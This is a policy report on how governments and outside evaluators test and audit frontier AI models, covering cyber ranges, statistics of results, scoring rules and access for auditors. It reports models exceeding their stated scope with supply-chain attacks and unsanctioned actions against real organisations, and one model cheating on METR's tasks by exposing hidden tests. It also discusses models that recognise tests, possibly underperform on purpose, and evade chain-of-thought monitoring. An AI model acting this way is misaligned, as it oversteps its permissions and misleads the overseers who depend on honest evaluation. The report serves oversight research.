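The institute then built harder ranges. It worked with the security company SpecterOps on the hardest, Zero Energy, and the NCSC helped review the design. The network had stronger defences, and the builders planted no route through it for the model to find. They expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

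The set-up may explain part of that success. A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than the testers had intended, though no login credentials. The testers had also disabled the models' safeguards, and the network was smaller and simpler than most real ones, with no human defenders watching it. The NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. UK AISI, however, thinks the newer models could do better with improved tools, a larger budget or a human guide. Because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, the test supports the comparison between generations better than it supports any claim about real companies.

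In September the institute published a different kind of test. It gave GPT-6 Astra a security task with a stated scope to see whether the model would attack software outside it. The testers ran the task in a simulation and switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour. The model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people's systems rely on) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

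Some of these attacks may have come from a misunderstanding. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as consent. But in some of those cases its reasoning included the observation that the reply was probably automated. It still attacked occasionally after the testers rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed, local parts of the environment. The main doubt is whether the model behaved differently because it noticed that it was in a simulation. The institute considered it possible that the model would attempt similar attacks outside a simulation.

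In August, UK AISI disclosed 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during its own cyber tests, some of them aimed at real people and organisations, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, so they did not break out of containment. It had also turned off the developers' cyber filters. The programmer Simon Willison found the outcome entirely unsurprising in those conditions. Testers who remove safeguards need stronger containment than ordinary users do. SecurityBrief UK reports that the institute has since tightened its rules on internet access and added monitoring that can stop a model while it is acting.

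### The case for keeping it voluntary

A government can start voluntary testing quickly. UK AISI was testing unreleased models within months of its creation and has never had a statutory basis. The US agencies designed their framework in two months, while the bills that would make testing compulsory are still in Congress. Agreements are also easier to change than laws. CAISI's agreements leave room for a rapid response to new developments, which is useful when a test range takes five months to build and the first model properly tested on it solves it.

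A second argument for voluntary testing is that it encourages candour. A developer that hands over a model without its safeguards, explains how the system works and helps the testers get the most from it gives them more help than a law could easily specify. If a bad result could block the release, the developer would have a reason to provide only what the law required. This is plausible, and OpenAI's openness about the ChatGPT Agent flaws fits it. But Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, points out that drug companies run clinical trials under rules set by the Food and Drug Administration, so other industries do produce evidence under compulsion. Candour in a voluntary system also depends on how the government behaves. Analysts told the *Wall Street Journal*, whose report Hindustan Times carried, that the June order could lead companies to change their release plans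 if they feared that security officials would judge a model risky and delay its release.

The strongest argument for testing with the government may be its expertise. Government testers, unlike most private evaluators, can work with people who know which real systems are weak and what hostile states can already do. The NCSC helped design Zero Energy, which is a modest public example. A mandatory system could use the same people, so this is more an argument for government testing than for making it voluntary.

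Hatheway objects that reviewing a model without consequence is not meaningful oversight. That is a fair description of the law, but it understates the value of the information, because network owners can act on a test result even if the developer ignores it, provided the result is published. After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC told British organisations to reassess their defences and to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

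### Results that stay inside the government

In June 2026, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the new order. The agencies finished the framework in August, and Congress began asking about the missing reports that month. CAISI was still not publishing its research in November, according to AP.

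Partners have published some of CAISSI's work. In July, UK AISI published a joint assessment of the open-weight model Kimi K3, which found it behind the leading closed US models in cyber ability. Scale AI announced the chemistry test and some of its results in October. Neither includes CAISSI's findings on an unreleased American model, where its access is most valuable.

The centre is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's by AP's count. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July, put the British institute at almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. On either figure, the United States, which has the leading developers, spends far less than Britain on testing their models. The cost of running the models is probably not the main constraint, since a dozen runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy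 would cost about $2,000. The centre needs people who can design such tests and interpret the results.

The centre has also lacked stable leadership. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. Two former officials told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. AP reported no case of an altered finding, but outsiders could not detect one while the centre publishes nothing.

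Government testers can lack influence even within the government. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before the Commerce Department's order took them offline in June, and that the results apparently had little effect on the decision. Transformer also notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their latest models listed several weaknesses found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found less, or it may have reported its findings in confidence.

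### The dispute over British access

UK AISI has more money and publishes more, but it depends on foreign companies, and in September 2026 it did not get access to at least one important model. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first giving the institute access to it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He also said his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

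Later that month Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until the US government had reviewed them. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, a senior US official explained that Washington wanted to secure American systems first and had followed the same policy with every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report, according to Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

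The American reasoning is understandable, since a model that finds flaws in widely used software is a risk in anyone's hands until someone fixes those flaws. But the policy makes the British institute test second, even though it is better funded than its US counterpart. If a US review takes most of the time before a launch and the developer doesn't delay the launch, the British institute may get only a few days, or may have to test after release.

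In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, and The Indian Express notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. OpenAI later said the institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release, which is firmer evidence that the institute still had access to OpenAI's models. It is still unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. Narayan warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

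## Reading what a test result shows

After the testers report, an official has to decide what the result supports. A model that completes an attack in a test has that ability, at least under the test's conditions, but a failure shows only that the testers did not get it to succeed. Another team with better tools or a larger budget might have. Officials should therefore read every capability score as a minimum. Engadget reports that UK AISI stressed this about its results on the simulated network Zero Energy.

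A success can also mislead, because the model may have found the answer in a file the testers forgot to hide, or memorised it in training. Testers can often catch this by reading the record of what the model did, but the record of a failure cannot rule out that a better attempt would have succeeded.

Tests of safeguards also give stronger evidence of danger than of safety. One successful attack proves that the safeguards can fail, while a hundred unsuccessful ones show only that these attackers did not get through. If a rule requires a developer to prove that a model lacks an ability, testing can provide only partial proof, and its strength depends partly on the number of attempts.

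### How many attempts are enough

If a model succeeds with probability p in each independent attempt, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. After n failures and no success, testers can calculate the largest p for which such a run would still be at least 5% likely, the conventional threshold for plausibility. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 26% for ten attempts. For 30 or more attempts, 3/n is a good approximation.

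| Failures, with no success | Highest true rate still open, at 95% confidence | Chance of at least one success in ten new tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 26% | about 95% |
| 30 | about 10% | about 63% |
| 100 | about 3% | about 26% |
| 300 | about 1% | about 10% |

The last column matters because an attacker can often try again. Even if a model fails all ten attempts in a test, its success rate could still be high enough that someone who tried ten more times would almost certainly succeed. Getting the open rate below 1% takes about 300 attempts. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 300 runs would cost about $50,000, which a government can afford. But the median run lasted 15.4 hours, so testers would have to run many at once or wait more than six months.

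Mixed results also leave a wide range of plausible success rates. In UK AISI's earlier network test, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. The exact 95% interval, which covers the true rates that fit the count reasonably well, runs from about 7% to 65% for the first and from about 26% to 88% for the second. This large overlap doesn't prove that the versions are equally good, but a direct comparison is also inconclusive. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two counts, there is a 37% chance of seeing a gap at least this large between equally good versions. To have a good chance of telling a true rate of 30% from one of 60%, the testers would need about 40 runs of each version.

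A few runs are enough to distinguish two models when their success rates are very different. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, which puts its true success rate above about 78%, by the same calculation in reverse. If GPT-5.6 Sol also made 12 attempts and failed them all, its true rate is below about 22%, far from Astra's range.

All of this assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts at the same task rarely are. Every run on Zero Energy had the same configuration error, which let the model forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network, according to Help Net Security. If the error made the attack possible, it did so in all 12 runs, and the count is much stronger evidence about that one network than about well-defended networks in general. A broken tool or a badly worded instruction can also spoil every attempt, so ten failures may be no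 more informative than one.

Treating repeated attempts at the same task as independent can greatly understate how often a model might succeed. Suppose testers report no successes in 100 attempts, ten at each of ten tasks. If attempts at the same task always end the same way, the testers have only ten independent observations, and the highest success rate they can't rule out at 95% confidence is 26% instead of 3%.

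### What counts as a success

A result also depends on the scoring rules, as METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gives the model software tasks and establishes how long each takes a skilled person, from a few minutes to an entire day. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate. In simplified form the curve is P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where P is the success rate, t is the human time for a task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, P is one half.

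GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model made intermediate submissions containing concealed code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

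| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The differences are so large because few tasks determine the upper end of the curve. Only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so rescoring a few can move the horizon by weeks of work. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The problem predates GPT-5.6 Sol. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

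None of the three values is simply correct. Counting cheating as failure gives a cautious estimate of what the model can do within the rules, but the estimate may be too low, because a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. An official worried about cyberattacks might still care about those attempts, because finding a way into hidden files is a hacking skill. METR believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate also depends partly on the test.

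METR did not treat any of the figures as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. That judgement was reasonable, but METR based it mostly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, rather than on the test itself.

In November METR extended its tasks, and the additions include much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models designed new evaluations, METR staff judged none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Harder tasks allow the test to measure more capable models, but open-ended ones require human judges, who disagree among themselves. The full title of the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,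 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### From a score to harm

Even an accurate score only measures performance on test tasks, which differ from what an attacker has to do. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR had acknowledged in its original tasks. A computer can score all the tasks automatically, no other agent interferes, resources are rarely scarce and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends suggest. The criticism applies less well to hacking, where an attacker often gets automatic feedback, because a stolen password either works or doesn't. But most tests leave out the defenders who may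 notice a failed attempt on a real network.

The best direct evidence on how a model's test scores relate to real harm comes from a biology laboratory experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

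The main outcome was finishing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are about as consistent with models hindering novices as with models doubling their chances. The trial therefore doesn't show that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

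The researchers later pooled the results of all five laboratory tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI access multiplied the success rate for a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models also got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This suggests modest help, but the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. An official who would accept a small increase in novices' success but not a doubling would still be unsure, because the range includes both.

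The result could overstate or understate the real risk. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would be serious obstacles for a real attacker. But 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for analysis, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. More practised users or newer models might do better, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

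Results were quite different in a digital-only study by Scale AI, where novices with models beat an internet-only group on nearly all biology tasks and beat experts on several benchmarks. Nearly 90% reported that safeguards had posed no meaningful barrier to getting sensitive information. This result and the laboratory result can both be right. Models may be far better at answering questions than at helping beginners do laboratory work, or the beginners in the laboratory may have asked poor questions. Hong and colleagues think both explanations may be true.

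DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI developed with CAISSI, also tests written answers rather than laboratory work. It has 600 questions, so the best score, about 67%, has a margin of error of only about four percentage points either way if the questions are independent. But the benchmark measures only whether a model can answer correctly and is willing to do so. To estimate the extra risk from a model that scores 67%, an official would also need to know how chemists and novices with a search engine score on the same questions, and how often a correct answer leads to a working product.

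The result on models' willingness to answer is easier to use because it is direct evidence of a fault in their behaviour, regardless of how useful the answers would be to an attacker. FedScoop reports that Scale expected models to answer less often when they judged the risk to be high and the benefit small, but found no such pattern.

An average score can also hide changes in the part of a benchmark that matters. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each test-taker. It found that many tasks were no longer informative, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks. Suppose every recent model answers the same 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a new model raises the score on the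 20 harder questions from 4 to 12. The overall score rises only from 84 to 92, but the score on the hard questions triples.

### Weak elicitation

Testers can miss an ability because they gave the model the wrong software or too little time. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with the benchmark's neutral software. It scored 99.9% with software adapted to the provider's models, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The neutral score is fairer for comparing developers, but the higher score is more useful for judging danger, since an attacker has no reason to use neutral software.

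A limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, affects the result in the same way. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens. If testers had stopped every run at ten million, they would probably have recorded 12 failures.

Testers partly address this by getting help from the developer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its agent software, access to the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual restrictions. Testers can also raise the budget in steps and plot the results. If the success rate is still climbing when the budget runs out, the model probably has more ability than the final score suggests. If the rate levelled off well before then, testers have better reason to think that a larger budget wouldn't help, though a different tool still might.

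### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by the blogger Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra did. METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment.

A model that recognises a test can bias the results in different directions. It might behave unusually well because it suspects that someone is watching, or take a risk because it has concluded that the situation isn't real. It might also hold back an ability. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biological tests, and Zvi worried about deliberate underperformance, though mainly for general reasons. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish deliberate underperformance from an ordinary decline.

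Testers read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, for signs that it has recognised the test. This works only while the reasoning is honest and readable, and OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded such monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. METR supports OpenAI's practice of not training against the chain of thought, because that training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. Records of ordinary use also help. OpenAI monitored the model's use inside the company and told METR about incidents, which gave METR evidence from outside the test.

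METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour because it was so easy to see. If a later model appeared much better behaved, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks testers can't determine whether this has happened using conventional tests before release, and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Changes after the test

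Developers often change a model between testing and release, sometimes because of the test. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol, resisted jailbreaks less well than earlier models, and adjusted when both refuse high-risk requests. The adjustment was sensible, but any earlier safeguard scores are for a version that nobody will use. Testers have to repeat at least the affected tests on the final version.

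The two ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that a developer can also change what a model achieves by updating the software around it, even months after release. Tests change too. UK AISI plans to strengthen the isolation of Zero Energy and to test models from starting points both inside and outside the network, according to Mathur. A lower score next year may therefore not mean a weaker model. Officials should record the dated versions of the model and the test with each result, and ask for a new result when either changes substantially.

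### What a report must state

For an official to use a result, the testers' report on it should state:

1. The exact version of the model, the date of the test, whether safeguards were on, and any later changes. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns in its abstract that, with the cyber safeguards off, the results do not describe the models in public use.
2. The tools, instructions, time and money the model had for each attempt, and whether more of them was still improving its results.
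3. The number of tasks, attempts and successes, with an interval. This includes abandoned attempts, such as the GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy that an infrastructure fault cut short.
4. Anything the attempts had in common that could make them succeed or fail together.
5. The scoring rule, how the testers treated cheating, and how the result changes under another reasonable rule.
6. Whether the model could have seen the material before. OpenAI could not rule this out for the published sources behind its drug-chemistry test, as Infobae's *OpenAI creó una prueba para medir si la IA puede razonar* (2026) reports. Scale keeps DualChem's questions private for this reason.
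7. Separate results for different skills. In the drug-chemistry test, GPT-6 Astra earned 95.4% of the credit for reconstructing molecules but only about half for choosing compounds.
8. A baseline. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, uses 408 chemistry questions with four options each, so blind guessing would score about 25%. Scores for earlier models, experts and novices with a search engine would be more informative still.
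9. What the testers did to detect a model that recognised the test or held back, and what they found.
10. Who could have stopped publication. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions of METR's that depended on confidential information, although METR made no changes to its conclusions after OpenAI's review.
11. Which steps between the score and real harm the test left out. For Zero Energy these include getting past a security team and attacking the cloud services that most organisations use.

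## Having the result replicated and audited

A test report can look complete and still be wrong. The tester may have miscounted, used faulty tasks or left out an inconvenient run, and readers would not know. A second party can check a result in four ways, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Check | Access the checker needs | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the developer's report | The report, ideally without redactions | Contradictions, missing details, conclusions that go beyond the evidence | Anything wrong in the records behind the report |
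| Re-scoring the records | The record of every attempt, and the scoring rules | Miscounts, cheating scored as success, attempts left out of the total | Attempts the developer never handed over; a set-up that held the model back |
| Rerunning the test | The same model version, tasks, software and budget | Lucky or selected runs; a score from a different version of the model | Faulty tasks; answers the model had memorised |
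| Testing the same claim with a new team and new tasks | The model, usually without safeguards, and freedom to choose tasks and tools | Results that depend on one set of tasks or one team's methods | Abilities that neither team drew out; models the developer kept hidden |

A fresh test gives the strongest evidence, but it does not replace the other checks. If the new team gets a different answer, someone still has to go through the original records, and perhaps repeat the original test, to find out why.

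### Access and levels of assurance

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, observed that outside auditors of the leading closed models mostly had "black-box" access, which let them send queries and read the outputs. Auditors with this access can run question sets and try jailbreaks, but they cannot fine-tune the model to see whether a suppressed ability returns, which requires "white-box" access to the weights and internal workings. Checking whether the test questions were in the training data requires what Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, to the developer's data, code and internal test results.

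*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it shows how the system behaves and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with the position of Casper and colleagues that a rigorous audit needs more. They also described a compromise for developers worried about theft, in which auditors can run any analysis on the weights but cannot copy them.

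Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, treat replication as one part of a wider audit that draws on information the public cannot see. They define four levels of assurance:

- Level 1 takes a few weeks to a few months and covers one system, mostly through queries. The auditor takes the company's statements largely on trust, and can catch dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out.
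- Level 2 takes months. The auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests, interviews staff and confirms that the audited model is the one in use. This can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but probably not a hidden training run.
- Level 3 lasts for years. The auditor can examine anything in the company and tracks its use of computing closely enough to notice a major undisclosed training run.
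- Level 4 is meant to withstand determined deception. It adds checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections, and might one day support an agreement between the United States and China.

The levels measure how much of the company the auditor has seen and how much the conclusion depends on the company's own statements. Even an excellent new test of a single model could therefore be level 1. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first level 1 audits. They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

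Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. A $1 million audit would cost a company at California's $500 million revenue threshold 0.2% of a year's revenue, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for large developers.

### Why a rerun may not be enough

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, 62.7% and 99.9%, are both correct, but they come from different software and different reasoning settings. With the standard software, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the provider's software, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two at the same reasoning setting. At the maximum setting, the model scored 62.7% with the standard software and 98.6%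 with the provider's, so the software made a difference of about 36 points. Even with reasoning set to "none", it scored 96.7% with the provider's software. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

A team that repeated the test with the same model and puzzles but the other software would have reported a failed replication, even though nobody had made a mistake. The difference in software also distorted comparisons between models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard software. The like-for-like gap was still large, at 62.7% to 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown weeks earlier how much the set-up mattered.

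SWE-bench Pro had faults in the tasks themselves. The benchmark asks a model to make changes to real software projects and runs hidden tests on the result. Frontier models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken (27.4% of all tasks), and a separate review by software engineers found 249 (34.1%). Some hidden tests required details that the instructions didn't mention, and others passed incomplete work.

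These faults make an 80.3% score hard to interpret. A model with that score passes about 587 tasks and fails 144. Even if all 144 failures were on tasks the engineers rejected, the model would have passed the other 105 rejected tasks. On the 482 tasks they did not reject, its success rate could be anywhere from 70% to 100%. A rerun would have confirmed the 80.3% without revealing the faults, which show up only when someone inspects the tasks or writes new ones.

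OpenAI has a stake in the result of its SWE-Bench Pro audit because its own models compete on the benchmark. But *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outside audit of the whole set, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable and says the maintainers never replied. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI withdrew its earlier advice that others adopt the benchmark.

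### Attempts to reproduce the Mythos findings

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) notes that external researchers received no access to Mythos under Anthropic's partner programme, Project Glasswing, so they could not rerun Anthropic's tests. Several of them instead tested whether models they did have access to could find the flaws Anthropic had made public.

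The best-known attempt came from AISLE, a company that runs an AI system for finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight models the faulty function from FreeBSD, an operating system, and an explanation of its context. All eight found the flaw, including a small, cheap model that anyone can download. On a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, only one model recovered the whole argument. Fort concluded that the system around the model matters more than the model, a conclusion that also supports buying AISLE's product. He said he had not tested whether these models could find the flaws unaided in a large body of code.

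A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw after FreeBSD's developers had fixed the function. Fort ran six models three times each on both versions. The models flagged the faulty version in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18. This weakens the original result considerably, because a model that flags most code as faulty will "find" any flaw it is pointed at. In a large project, its false alarms would make the real flaws hard to find.

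Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, set a harder task in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models whole files and a simple instruction to look for flaws. Each model had eight attempts at each of two flaws, and no attempt produced a complete answer. In the three closest attempts, two on FreeBSD and one on OpenBSD, the model ranked the right function first and explained part of the problem. The models did much better when given only the faulty function. Semgrep recommends using a conventional filter to pick out suspicious code before a model examines it, and admits that this finding suits it.

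By the calculation for repeated failures, eight failures still leave open a success rate of up to about 31%.

Outsiders can re-score Semgrep's results because it published them run by run. Semgrep wrote that, when shown only the function, DeepSeek R1 missed the FreeBSD flaw five times and gave no answer three times. But the run-by-run table shows that the model named the right function at least three times. The text appears to repeat the whole-file result by mistake. The error does not change Semgrep's conclusion, but readers could not have found it from the text alone.

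*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) told the models which file to examine for each of six flaws. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. The security firm Vidoc reported more success in *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026), which argues that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 already provide the key building blocks, although making them work reliably remains difficult.

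These experiments tested parts of the claim that other models could not match Mythos at finding such flaws. They did not test Anthropic's main claim, that Mythos could find them largely by itself. The claim about other models matters for marginal risk, because withholding Mythos achieves less if attackers can find the same flaws with a free model. But *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that AISLE's models had been told where to look and what to look for, and the search is a large part of the work. A headline such as The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* therefore went well beyond the evidence.

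Mythos solved 73% of UK AISI's expert-level hacking exercises. A year earlier, no model could solve any of them. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* reports that independent evaluations put Mythos well ahead of other models. It is still uncertain how much of Anthropic's result came from the model and how much from the software around it and the number of attempts. Finding out would require giving Mythos and a public model the same tools, budget and code, some of it already repaired, and counting the confirmed flaws and false alarms. Only Anthropic, or a tester it gives access to, could run that comparison.

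### Tests that cannot be published in full

Researchers normally make replication possible by publishing everything, but this can cause harm when the tests measure dangerous capabilities. The answer key to a biology test may help someone make a weapon. Publishing a working attack on unpatched software makes the attack easier for others to use. Once a test is public, developers can also train on it, deliberately or by accident, which makes later scores less informative.

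Secrecy also hides flaws in tests. Outsiders could find the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro because they could read them, but they could not check the NSA's classified cyber benchmark this way.

A government can widen access in stages by publishing the method, the scoring rules and a few harmless sample tasks, and giving the full test to a second team with the necessary clearance. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's questions. Auditors can also plant distinctive text in the test to check later whether a model has trained on it. Secure computing environments can hide the questions from the developer and the model's weights from the auditor. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

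Testers can also file their questions, measures and criteria for success with an overseer before they see any results, so they cannot quietly choose a more convenient measure afterwards. Another advantage of a fresh test is that the second team writes its own tasks and never needs the original questions. But the claim being tested must be more precise than "no significant help with a biological weapon", or the two teams may test different things.

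### Who could do the auditing

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to conduct most audits under public oversight. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models, and that leaving audits to the state would concentrate too much power in one institution. These arguments are reasonable, but several of the paper's contributors work for organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, that could gain from a market for private audits. Brundage's institute, AVERI, supports requiring audits of all frontier developers, according to AP.

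Government testers can hold security clearances and take no money from developers, but they usually depend on developers for access and on politicians for their budgets and permission to publish. The US testing centre's $10 million a year would pay for at most about ten level 2 audits if the centre did nothing else.

Federally funded research centres share some of these strengths. Their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, which keeps them independent of developers' money. The Federation of American Scientists proposes them as assessors, partly because the NSA director both sets and applies the cyber threshold. It compares its proposed procedure to the government's programme for authorising cloud services. The centres it names are strongest in defence and cybersecurity, so biological risks would probably need a different assessor.

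Non-profit evaluators such as METR have much of the specialised skill, but they are small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR has between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research 15 to 20. Philanthropy can free a non-profit from relying on developers' fees, but it still needs their goodwill to get access to the next model. A contract can also give the developer some control over an evaluator's conclusions, as with OpenAI's right to block some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol.

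Paid private firms could grow fastest, but they have the most obvious conflict of interest. An auditor that hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient, even if its fee does not depend on the result. Financial auditors face limits on the share of their annual fees that can come from one client, typically 10% or 15%. Those limits would be hard to apply to frontier AI because there are so few developers. A firm with five equal clients gets 20% of its fees from each. To get down to 10%, it would need at least ten equal clients or a lot of other work.

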